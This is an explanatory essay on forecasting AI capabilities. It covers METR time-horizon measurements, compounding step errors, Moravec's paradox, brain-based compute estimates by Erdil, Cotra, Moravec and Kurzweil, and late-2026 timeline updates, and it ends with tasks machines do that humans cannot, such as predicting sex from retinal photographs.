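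The 50% figures for the best models are very uncertain. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it used. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly earlier model, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left METR little basis for an upper limit. METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks in January. Of the 31 tasks that were at least eight hours long, it had timed people on only 5 and estimated the times for the rest.

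Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and doesn't show whether a model performs reliably. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow the same trend. Both can be right, because the 80% horizon can grow as fast as the 50% horizon and still be shorter. In spring 2026, Mythos succeeded 80% of the time on tasks about as long as those GPT-5 had completed 50% of the time nine months earlier.

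METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the fitted curve for Mythos gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes if its 80% horizon is three hours, or about 10 minutes if it is four. The estimates differ so much because METR has little data for that part of the curve. Still, they suggest that a model that often finishes a two-day task may be far from finishing a short one 99% of the time.

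The figures are lower still for real work. Naam uses data from inside two AI companies and finds 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while work in a company often depends on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge. METR's human times are also long because its experts start each task without that background. Naam notes that someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster.

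The horizon also varies greatly between kinds of task. METR (2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that horizons on software tasks were doubling every two to six months, while the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software was doubling about every 20 months. Adding one more nine of reliability, which means driving ten times as far between failures, would take about five and a half years at that rate. Tesla had not yet removed its safety monitors when METR made the estimate, and the rate may have changed since.

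### Errors over many steps

Long tasks are harder partly because they offer more chances to fail. If a task has n steps, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ:

| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Each extra nine of reliability per step, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, lets a model complete tasks ten times as long with about the same overall success rate. A modest improvement in single steps can therefore turn a model that almost never finishes a long project into one that usually does.

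If this were the whole explanation, a model's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, since 0.5 raised to the power 0.32 is 0.8. A 50% horizon of 16 hours would mean an 80% horizon of about 5 hours. The published 80% horizon for Mythos is 3 to 4 hours, so something else must contribute.

Some tasks are much harder for a model than others of the same length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Letting it try again would help only with the mixed third. Whatever makes one attempt fail will often make the same model's next attempt fail too.

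Compounding errors can't be a barrier in principle, because people finish projects with many thousands of steps. They make mistakes all the time, but they notice most of them. A worker who gets 1% of steps wrong but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors has a final error rate of 0.1%, which raises the chance of completing 100 steps correctly from 37% to 90%. Drivers also correct themselves when they drift towards the edge of a lane, and NVIDIA's engineers had to add simulated examples so that their network could learn to do this. A programmer whose code fails a test can fix it and run the test again, but a driver who notices a pedestrian too late has no time to correct the mistake.

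## Estimating difficulty and dates from human ability

Steps 1 to 4 don't show how long engineers will need to build a machine that does a task. Researchers have tried to estimate this from other facts about people, such as how quickly they do the task, how long ago the ability evolved and how much computing a brain does.

### What a brain does in a second

Neurons are slow compared with computer chips. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, according to Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), and most fire far less often. Yet people recognise a face in a fraction of a second. If each step in the brain's calculation must wait for neurons to fire, recognising a face can take no more than about 100 steps in a row. Neuroscientists call this the 100-step rule.

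The rule limits how many steps can follow one another, but not how much work the brain does at each step. If a billion of the brain's 100 billion or so neurons fired once in each of 100 steps, they would fire 100 billion times in all. A program that recognised faces in the same way would have few steps, with a great many simple calculations in each. Neural networks work this way, since each layer is one step.

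Ilya Sutskever used the argument to predict what neural networks could do. In a 2015 guest post, *A Brief Overview of Deep Learning*, he reasoned that a neuron fires no more than 100 times a second, or about 10 times in a tenth of a second. He concluded that a large network with 10 layers could do anything a person can do in a tenth of a second. He added that this was not a scientific fact, because real neurons might be much more powerful than artificial ones. Gradient Flow's *Deep Learning oral traditions*, which reports on one of his early talks, limits the claim to perception.

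This supports step 4 because it implies that a network with suitable weights exists. Sutskever told David Beyer in an interview that year that the main question to ask about any model was whether some setting of its weights would solve the problem. If so, the rest was a matter of collecting data and training. He and Alex Krizhevsky, who had written unusually fast code for graphics chips, set out to show this for vision. Their network had eight layers of weights, and its results in 2012 began the breakthrough in object recognition.

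The argument was an excellent reason to try, but its estimate of the number of layers was too low. By the time of the interview, the best vision networks had about 25 layers, and later ones had more than 100. A ten-layer network that sees as well as a person may still exist, even if no known training method can find it. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a forum post, criticises Sutskever for repeating the argument in 2024, because the argument treats an artificial neuron as equivalent to a living one. If imitating one living neuron took five artificial layers, imitating ten firings in a row would take 50. Engineers can build a network that deep too, so the objection affects the estimated number of layers more than the conclusion that a network could do the task.

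Andrew Ng, who led the AI team at the Chinese company Baidu, offered business executives a looser rule. Ng (2016) wrote in *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now* that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or soon. His examples were spotting suspicious behaviour on security video, judging whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian, and finding abusive posts online.

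The rule worked well for tasks like these but would have been a very bad guide to AI's limits. Ng didn't claim that longer tasks were out of reach, though a reader could easily have concluded that. By METR's measure, the best models of spring 2026 could complete about half of the software tasks that take an expert 16 hours, or 57,600 seconds. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, points out that the table in Ng's article of what AI could do at the time contains no programming, mathematics, question answering or image generation.

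Some tasks that take people less than a second have turned out to be hard for machines, such as tightening a grip on a slipping glass. Ng's own caveat helps explain why. He warned that a photo tagger might need hundreds of thousands of labelled pictures and a speech recogniser tens of thousands of hours of audio. Nobody has comparable recordings of touch. A quick response means that the calculation behind it is short, but learning to make it may have taken long experience, as when a doctor recognises a rash in half a second after twenty years of practice.

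### Moravec's paradox

Ng's rule is nearly the reverse of Moravec's paradox. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but that it was difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. People recognise a cat quickly and without effort, so the task should be easy for AI by Ng's rule and hard by Moravec's. It was hard in 1988 and had become easy by 2016. The task and the human brain had not changed, but computers had become much faster and labelled photographs had become plentiful.

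Moravec attributed the paradox to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so human brains do these things extremely well and without conscious effort. Abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old, and people are still bad at it. A machine therefore needs less skill to match people at algebra than at walking.

*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024), an essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, makes this explanation more precise. Evolution can't have written finished skills into the genes, because there isn't room. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which at two bits each come to 750 megabytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, which at one byte each would need 100 terabytes, over 100,000 times as much. The genes can specify only the brain's general layout, its way of learning and some instincts. Evolution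 mostly improved the method of learning.

On this view, the hardest tasks for AI should be those that use abilities that are old and mattered greatly for survival or reproduction. Erdil adds the second condition because communication is an old ability, yet people communicate slowly compared with computers. He suggests that being good at communication brought little advantage while the rest of the species was bad at it.

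He also thinks people misjudge how hard a task is because they go by how much people differ at it. Evolution has made everyone good at seeing and walking, so these seem easy, while mathematics seems hard because people's ability varies enormously. As a rough test, the further the best people are ahead of the typical person after equal training, the sooner AI should take over the task. In December 2024 Erdil expected AI to automate the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing and composing, and parts of senior management before the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

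Two years later, much of this looks right. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that AI had helped settle a mathematical problem open for 87 years. Models were also completing software tasks that take people days. Meanwhile, none of the nine general-purpose models that Artificial Analysis tested could get laundry into a washing machine.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox* argues that such examples prove little, because researchers choose to discuss tasks on which people and machines differ. Many other tasks are easy for both, such as playing noughts and crosses or telling how bright an image is, and some are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. Researchers leave these out because they find them uninteresting.

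This effect can make difficulty for people and difficulty for AI look perfectly opposed even when they are unrelated. Suppose there are 400 tasks, with 100 in each of the four combinations of easy and hard for people and for AI. A task that is hard for people is then just as likely to be easy for AI as hard. If researchers ignore the 200 tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and every remaining task that is easy for people is hard for AI.

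The essay also questions the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired, such as the 1970s system STRIPS, could plan how to stack blocks but failed outside small worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about the real world needs common sense, which was supposed to be hard for computers. The essay suggests that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill, and that other factors may explain why some tasks are hard for AI. For example, a chess program can play millions of games and learn immediately who won, but nobody can quickly grade millions of legal arguments.

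The point about selection refutes the paradox as a general law, but it is weaker against Erdil's version, which made predictions about specific occupations before the results were known. Those predictions don't show that evolution is the reason, because software and mathematics are not only recent human skills but also come with large amounts of text and answers that a computer can check. Object and speech recognition better separate the effect of age from that of data, because seeing and hearing are ancient abilities for which engineers had plenty of examples. Computers became good at both before they could hold a conversation or write a useful program. The supply of data therefore seems to matter at least as much as an ability's age, and Erdil includes it in his account.

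According to the essay, relying on the paradox can also give false comfort about robots. Until the breakthrough of 2012, people cited computer vision as a skill that would stay hard. The main ideas behind that breakthrough dated from the 1980s, before Moravec's book, but they weren't practical until chips became faster.

The essay advises against trying to predict breakthroughs, because society has time to react after they happen. Factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. The advice is good for self-driving cars but less reassuring for AI that helps with AI research, because the company that builds such a model can start using it the same day.

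### Four resources and a missing algorithm

Erdil's 2025 essay uses the brain to estimate when AI will be able to do a task. He accepts that extending past trends works well for tasks that AI can already do to some extent. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and he thinks forecasters should ask what the brain needs in order to do them.

His unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. For any mental task that a brain can do, he argues that the following should be enough to build a neural network that does it:

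- 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run the network
- 10²⁴ FLOP to train it
- as much training data as a person receives in a lifetime
- a training algorithm much smaller than 100 megabytes, which a search using much less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP could find

Erdil estimates the computation needed to run the brain by counting its connections. Each of the 10¹⁴ connections fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and Erdil treats each firing as roughly one operation. That gives 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. A 30-year-old has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so a lifetime of learning takes 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ FLOP. The genome limits the algorithm's size, and physics limits the search by restricting how much useful computation could have taken place during the whole of evolution.

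By March 2025, developers had nearly everything on this list for most tasks. A single H100, a common AI chip, has about the raw processing power of a brain, and the largest training runs had passed 10²⁴ FLOP about two years earlier. AI still could not do many things that people can, so Erdil concluded that developers lacked the algorithm.

He then estimated the chance of finding it by 2030. He put all the computing that AI developers had used so far at between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP, and expected that total to grow a thousandfold by the end of the decade. He assumed that the amount needed to find the algorithm was equally likely to fall within any of the powers of ten between the current total and 10⁴⁵. A thousandfold increase covers 3 powers of ten, so starting from 10³⁰ the chance is

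3 / (45 − 30) = 20%

Starting from 10²⁶, it is 3/19, or about 16%. Erdil halved the 20% to allow for errors in the model, which left a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030.

The growth rate is plausible. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI data in which the computing used for leading models grew 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about five and a half years.

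The assumption about powers of ten is much harder to defend, and the result depends on it almost entirely:

| Where the answer might lie, starting from 10³⁰ FLOP | Chance of reaching it with 1,000 times more computing |
|---|---|
| Up to 10⁴⁵, each power of ten equally likely | 20% |
| Up to 10⁴⁰, each power of ten equally likely | 30% |
| Up to 10³⁶, each power of ten equally likely | 50% |
| Up to 10⁴⁵, each single FLOP equally likely | 1 in a trillion |

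The last row describes a blind search in which each operation has the same small chance of success. Engineers don't search like that, and spreading the probability over powers of ten is a common way to express ignorance of a number's size. But nothing about the brain implies that this is the right way to spread it. The 20% comes from Erdil's choice of how to spread the probability between end points taken from the brain.

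He also counts all AI computing as part of the search, although much of it trains designs engineers already know or answers users' questions. That makes 20% look too high. But engineers can reason about why a design failed, while evolution could only try mutations, so each operation used in the engineers' search may achieve far more than one in evolution's.

Erdil thinks the true figure is significantly above 10%, because AI may not need an algorithm as good as the brain's. Developers can make up for a worse one with more computing and spread the cost of training over millions of copies. He expects the first human-level systems to work this way. His list is meant to show what would be enough, so a machine that reached human level with a poor algorithm and 1,000 times the computing would not contradict it.

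Data is also a weak point in the list, because companies have a lifetime's worth of text and video but not of touch. For skilled handwork, they may be missing recordings of touch as much as an algorithm.

### Earlier estimates from the brain

Moravec made a simpler calculation of this kind in 1988. He started with the retina, which scientists understood best, and scaled up to 10¹³ operations a second for the whole brain. He expected supercomputers to reach that speed by about 2010, and human-level AI to arrive around the same time. According to Yudkowsky, supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not arrive then.

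Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, used a higher figure in 1999. According to the web page *Deep learning*, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. From this and the steady fall in the price of computing, he predicted human-level AI in 2029. That date looks much more reasonable now than it did for most of the years since 1999, but it rests on the same assumption as Moravec's failed forecast for 2010, that AI would arrive once computing was cheap enough.

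In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, added the cost of training. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives her results: a 10% chance of "transformative AI" by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. The term means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

She first made several guesses, or "anchors", about how many FLOP training such an AI would take. One was the computing done by all animal brains during evolution. Others assumed a network comparable to a human brain and varied the length of its training tasks, since a task that takes a year gives feedback much less often than one that takes a second. She then took a weighted average of the anchors. Finally, she estimated how quickly developers' "effective" computing, the number of operations adjusted for how efficiently their algorithms used them, would grow, and calculated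 when it would reach the required amount.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the anchors, the strange part of this method, held up well. They span an enormous range, but the extreme ones roughly cancel out, and the average is close to the most plausible anchor. The error was in the growth rate. Cotra expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, but their efficiency roughly tripled each year. Total effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the roughly 3.6-fold she expected. Covering twelve powers of ten takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

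Cotra had based the slower rate mainly on one study of image recognition. It found that the computing needed to match a particular 2012 network fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because nobody could work on that goal as directly as on a simple benchmark. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster at the frontier of AI than on a task where the easy gains have already been made. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

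The most careful forecast of this type misjudged how quickly programmers would improve their algorithms, which can't be estimated from biology. When a later analyst put the measured rates of improvement into an updated version of the model, it gave a date of 2030.

### Twenty watts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thinks no such calculation can work. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive as soon as engineers can give a computer 20 watts. Brains and chips use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything. Yudkowsky argues that they use computation just as differently, and that this would be obvious to anyone who knew in detail how both think.

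He thinks human-level AI will need less computing as people learn more about building minds. Forecasters can graph the available computing, but not the relevant knowledge or how much computing that knowledge saves. He compares Moravec to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

He is also confident that a machine could match a human mind with fewer operations than the brain uses. A chip can do a billion steps in a row every second, while a neuron can do at most 200. A fast machine can imitate many slow ones by doing their work in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible. In long division, for instance, each digit depends on the one before, so extra workers don't help much. Neurons are also noisy, so the brain has to use more of them to get an exact answer.

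The 20-watt comparison is a good objection to Moravec and Kurzweil, who treated the brain's computing as a sign of when AI would arrive. It works less well against Erdil's list. Twenty watts is enough power for a mind if you can build a brain, but knowing this doesn't help predict a date, because the date depends on when people learn how to build one. Erdil's 10¹⁵ FLOP per second may likewise be enough for anyone who has the right algorithm, and he says that the algorithm is missing. Yudkowsky's objection applies to the next stage, where Erdil uses the computing that evolution could have done to estimate how long human engineers will search. Evolution and engineers search so differently that 10⁴⁵ FLOP may have little to do with the amount engineers need.

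The brain-based approach has held up better since 2021 than Yudkowsky expected. Astral Codex Ten interpreted him as predicting a new kind of AI that would make Cotra's measurements irrelevant. As of early 2026 none had appeared, and models had improved fairly predictably as computing and algorithms improved. But Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late. He had reasoned that if the existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would find a faster one first. Instead, the existing methods turned out to be faster than Cotra thought.

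### Birds and aircraft

Flight is a case in which people did build a machine with a natural model. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo imagines an optimist and a sceptic arguing about it in the late 1800s. The optimist expects flying machines within a few years of engines matching bird muscle in power for their weight. The sceptic replies that nobody understands how birds steer and soar, and that evolution needed an immense number of generations to produce them.

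The optimist would have been right. Kokotajlo and a research assistant collected data on historical engines and found that powered flight came at about the time engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. The Wright brothers also needed insight and experiments, but he thinks these mainly affected who flew first, and that the decade depended on the engines. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, even a crude design would have flown.

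His main conclusion is that naming a remarkable property of the brain that AI lacks is a bad argument for pessimism unless the sceptic also shows that AI needs the property and that engineers won't find a way to produce it soon. Evolution produces complicated, efficient designs even when a simple, wasteful one would do the same job, because wasteful animals are less likely to survive. A bird that used energy as inefficiently as an aeroplane would probably die, but aeroplanes can refuel. The property he takes most seriously is sample efficiency. He sketches an argument that AI needs it and won't have it soon, but he doesn't accept the argument.

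Kokotajlo calls the comparison weak evidence that AI will arrive soon after computers match a human brain running for a human lifetime. It is a single case, and he would like to see a survey of other inventions that had a model in nature. Another important difference is that physics explains why an aircraft's power and weight matter so much, while the belief that computing plays the same role in AI comes from watching larger networks do better.

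If the comparison holds, the relevant date is around early 2023, when training runs passed Erdil's 10²⁴ FLOP. Less than four years later, AI was solving open problems in mathematics and doing long programming tasks, but it was still clumsy with dishes and laundry. This fits the optimist's story quite well for intellectual work but poorly for manual work.

### Sixty years of forecasts

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. He was badly wrong. The Cray-2, the fastest supercomputer of 1985, did about 2 billion calculations a second. Moravec's estimate for the brain is 5,000 times higher, and Erdil's is 500,000 times higher. These figures would have been a good reason to doubt Simon's date, but not to rule it out, because an efficient enough program might need less computing than a brain.

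Others made the opposite mistake. In a 2013 study of which jobs computers could take over, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne wrote that a computer's abilities ultimately depend on whether a programmer can write rules for every contingency. Erdil points out that neural networks disproved this within a decade. The rule was partly right, since tasks with clear criteria for success are still easier to automate, but now the reason is that a network can be trained against those criteria even if nobody can write down how to meet them.

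Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would keep working the way they did at the time. They could have used the heuristic to spot the mistake, because people do many things without being able to state rules for them, so doing those things can't require rules that a programmer can write down. Erdil finds the same mistake in the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu's inputs included the share of tasks exposed to language models, about 20%, and the share of those that would be worth automating, about 23%, which together give 4.6% of all tasks. The estimate leaves out every task that AI might learn to do in those ten years.

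| Forecaster | Forecast | Main basis | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon (1965) | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | The first AI programs | Wrong |
| Moravec (1988) | Human-level AI in about 2010 | The brain's computing | Wrong |
| Kurzweil (1999) | Human-level AI in 2029 | The brain's computing | Undecided |
| Robin Hanson (2012) | Human-level AI in a century or more | Experts' opinions of progress so far | Probably far too late |
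| Cotra (2020) | Even chance of transformative AI by 2052 | The brain's computing and growth trends | Probably too late |

Nearly all of these forecasters agreed that human-level AI was possible, but their dates range from 1985 to the next century, so accepting the heuristic barely limits the forecast. It also did little to limit Musk's repeated predictions about self-driving cars. Yudkowsky was also wrong in 1999 when, as a teenager, he gave 2020 as the most realistic date for an AI that would improve itself beyond human level.

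### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published some of the shortest current AI timelines on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will bring a "superhuman AI researcher", meaning AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo is one of the forecasters, but the update relies on measurements of recent progress instead of comparisons with birds or brains.

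The most important measurement came from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and they extend several trends to get a date:

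| What the forecasters extend | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| The group's full model, restricted to cases that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

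In an earlier version of the full model, the AI Futures Project also started from measurements, using METR's time horizons for coding to set how much effective compute AI would need to automate coding.

The heuristic plays a small part in these forecasts. Extending a trend to the level of the best human researchers assumes that machines can reach that level, and the existence of those researchers is a good reason to think they can. But their existence gives no reason to expect the trend to continue at its present rate. It also doesn't support predictions of superhuman ability, since no person has shown that level of ability.

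Measured trends have weaknesses too, and the group's dates have moved several times in a year. The December model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A few months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher then moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report. Less than three months before the November update, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%.

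Outsiders also can't check the key evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning for the 80% figure. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks the earlier dates are an improvement but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slows development down.

Naam disputes the trends themselves. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than either METR's trend or the group's earlier scenario implied. METR's and Naam's findings can both be accurate, because they come from different companies and different kinds of work. If AI research depends mainly on work without clear criteria for success, dates based on well-defined tasks will be too early.

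All these trends concern work that people do at a computer. There is much less data to extrapolate from for manual work. METR's two-minute time horizon for making coffee provides a starting point but doesn't show a trend.

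## Tasks that no human can do

A machine could do any task that a person can do, and machines can also do some tasks that no person can. For example, any phone can multiply two 100-digit numbers in a second.

Human failure is still some evidence that a task is impossible, and its strength depends on how hard people have tried. Let q be the chance that people would have succeeded by now if the task were possible. Their failure multiplies the odds that it is possible by 1 − q. Suppose the odds start even. If thousands of experts have worked on the task for decades and q is 80%, the odds become 5 to 1 against, a probability of about 17%. If nobody has seriously tried, q might be 1%, and the probability stays just below 50%.

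### Sex from a retinal photograph

Before 2018, researchers did not think that a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, showed whether a patient was male or female. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors in Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, trained a neural network on images from 284,335 patients and tested it on two other groups. Its AUC for predicting sex was 0.97, which means that if it scored one man's retina and one woman's, both chosen at random, it would rank them correctly 97% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

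*AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites evidence that eye doctors do no better than chance at telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. But they had no reason to practise, because the patient's sex is in the notes. They were therefore very unlikely to have learned to do it even if it was possible, so their failure was almost no evidence about whether the photographs contained that information.

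In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Other groups have since trained networks that do the task less well. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes one that was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the collection it was trained on and 78.6% on photographs from elsewhere.

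Some of the information is in features that people can measure. *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters* reports an AUC of 0.779 for judging the sex of young adults from known features such as the angles of blood vessels, the colour of the retina and the shape of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Women's discs tend to be more oval. It is still unclear what else the networks use, according to *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*.

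### Recorded race from X-rays

*AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) showed that neural networks could predict patients' recorded race from X-rays, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99. Radiologists can't do this. The researchers checked whether the networks were relying on body mass index, breast density or the diseases in the images, but each predicted race only slightly better than chance. The networks still worked on images badly degraded by filters.

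Race in a medical record is a social label, so a network might predict it from anything that differs between groups of patients. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined this possibility with ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately, even at other hospitals. They predicted race less accurately, and those predictions carried over poorly to other hospitals. The study concluded that the networks were predicting race indirectly, through other characteristics that differed between the groups.

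Ultrasound differs from X-rays, so this doesn't overturn the 2022 result. But it shows why we should interpret a machine's success as carefully as a human's, since predicting a label from one hospital's images may be a different task from predicting it from any hospital's.

### An exotic sphere

On 4 December 2026 OpenAI released six papers in which an internal AI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had been unable to resolve for decades.

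The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional sphere, because two coordinates give a position on it. The four-dimensional sphere is the equivalent surface that needs four coordinates. Two spaces have the same topology if a reversible map between them is continuous in both directions. They are smoothly equivalent if some such map is also smooth in both directions, with no corners or infinite slopes. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with y = x³, which maps the number line to itself. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, has an infinite slope at zero, so the map is not a smooth equivalence. The number line is still smoothly equivalent to itself, because y = x is smooth in both directions.

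The conjecture was that every space with the topology of the four-dimensional sphere is also smoothly equivalent to it. To disprove it, the model had to construct a space with that topology and rule out every possible smooth equivalence between it and the sphere. Mathematicians do this with an invariant, a quantity that must be the same for any two equivalent spaces, so two spaces with different values can't be equivalent. The lead paper uses an invariant based on Khovanov homology, which the topologist Mikhail Khovanov developed in the 1990s to study knots. A separate proof of one counterexample uses a different method, and the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

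Mathematicians had tried hard to settle the question, and for decades they had suspected that certain spaces were counterexamples. Around 2009, one team had finished two very computationally demanding calculations on a family of candidates when another mathematician proved that the whole family was ordinary. This history was only weak evidence that there were no counterexamples, because people had been able to check only a few candidates with a few methods.

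The model also depended on human work. *Khovanov homology and exotic 4-manifolds* had already used a tool from the same theory to distinguish other four-dimensional spaces, and the model's lead paper uses a version of that tool, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. The Stanford mathematician Ciprian Manolescu said the proof contains new ideas and partly relies on his work, as 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports. So although people hadn't found a counterexample, perhaps they could have with more time.

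An earlier OpenAI result, on how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart, suggests why a machine might succeed before a human does. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*, the model used tools that had been standard in algebraic number theory for decades, but mathematicians considered it far-fetched to apply them to this problem. A company can have a model try many more far-fetched ideas than a mathematician, who can spend a year on only a few.

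### Predicting how lives turn out

Machines also fail at some of these tasks. The Fragile Families Challenge used a study that had followed more than 4,000 American children since their births around 2000. The organisers gave teams nearly 13,000 variables about the families, collected by the time the children were nine, and six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families. The outcomes were the child's school grades and perseverance, whether the household had faced material hardship or eviction, and whether a parent had been laid off or had taken part in job training. Teams had to predict these outcomes for other families, whose results the organisers kept hidden.

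*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* notes that 160 teams took part and that their methods varied widely. Some built models from social theory, while others began with as many variables as possible. The organisers scored them with

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is what happened, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average in the training data. Perfect predictions score 1, and predicting the average for everyone scores about 0. In the results that Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, the best scores were about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well.

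A low score can mean that the teams missed something or that there was little to find. Only 6% of families in the training data had been evicted. Suppose half of all families had a 2% risk and the other half a 10% risk, with pure chance deciding the rest. Someone who knew every family's exact risk would still score only

0.04² / (0.06 × 0.94) ≈ 0.03

The best score for eviction could be close to the highest possible score or far below it. Since 160 teams with different methods all did poorly, the data were probably a bigger problem than the methods.

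Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 families from the study to learn why their lives were hard to predict. They think the causes may apply broadly and warn people who make high-stakes decisions not to expect accurate predictions.

### Is social prediction different in kind?

The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in a 2019 talk, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, that AI was making real progress on perception but that its use to predict social outcomes was "fundamentally dubious". He and Sayash Kapoor developed the argument in their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). In a perception task, such as recognising a cat in a photograph, the answer is already in the input, so more data and computing help a machine to find it. But whether a family will be evicted in six years may depend on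 an illness or a landlord's decision that hasn't happened yet.

They add that societies change, so patterns from one decade may not hold in the next, and that Earth may not have enough people to reveal every relevant pattern. In his talk, Narayanan gave the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It used 137 pieces of information and was right about 65% of the time. A formula that used only age and the number of previous offences was just as accurate.

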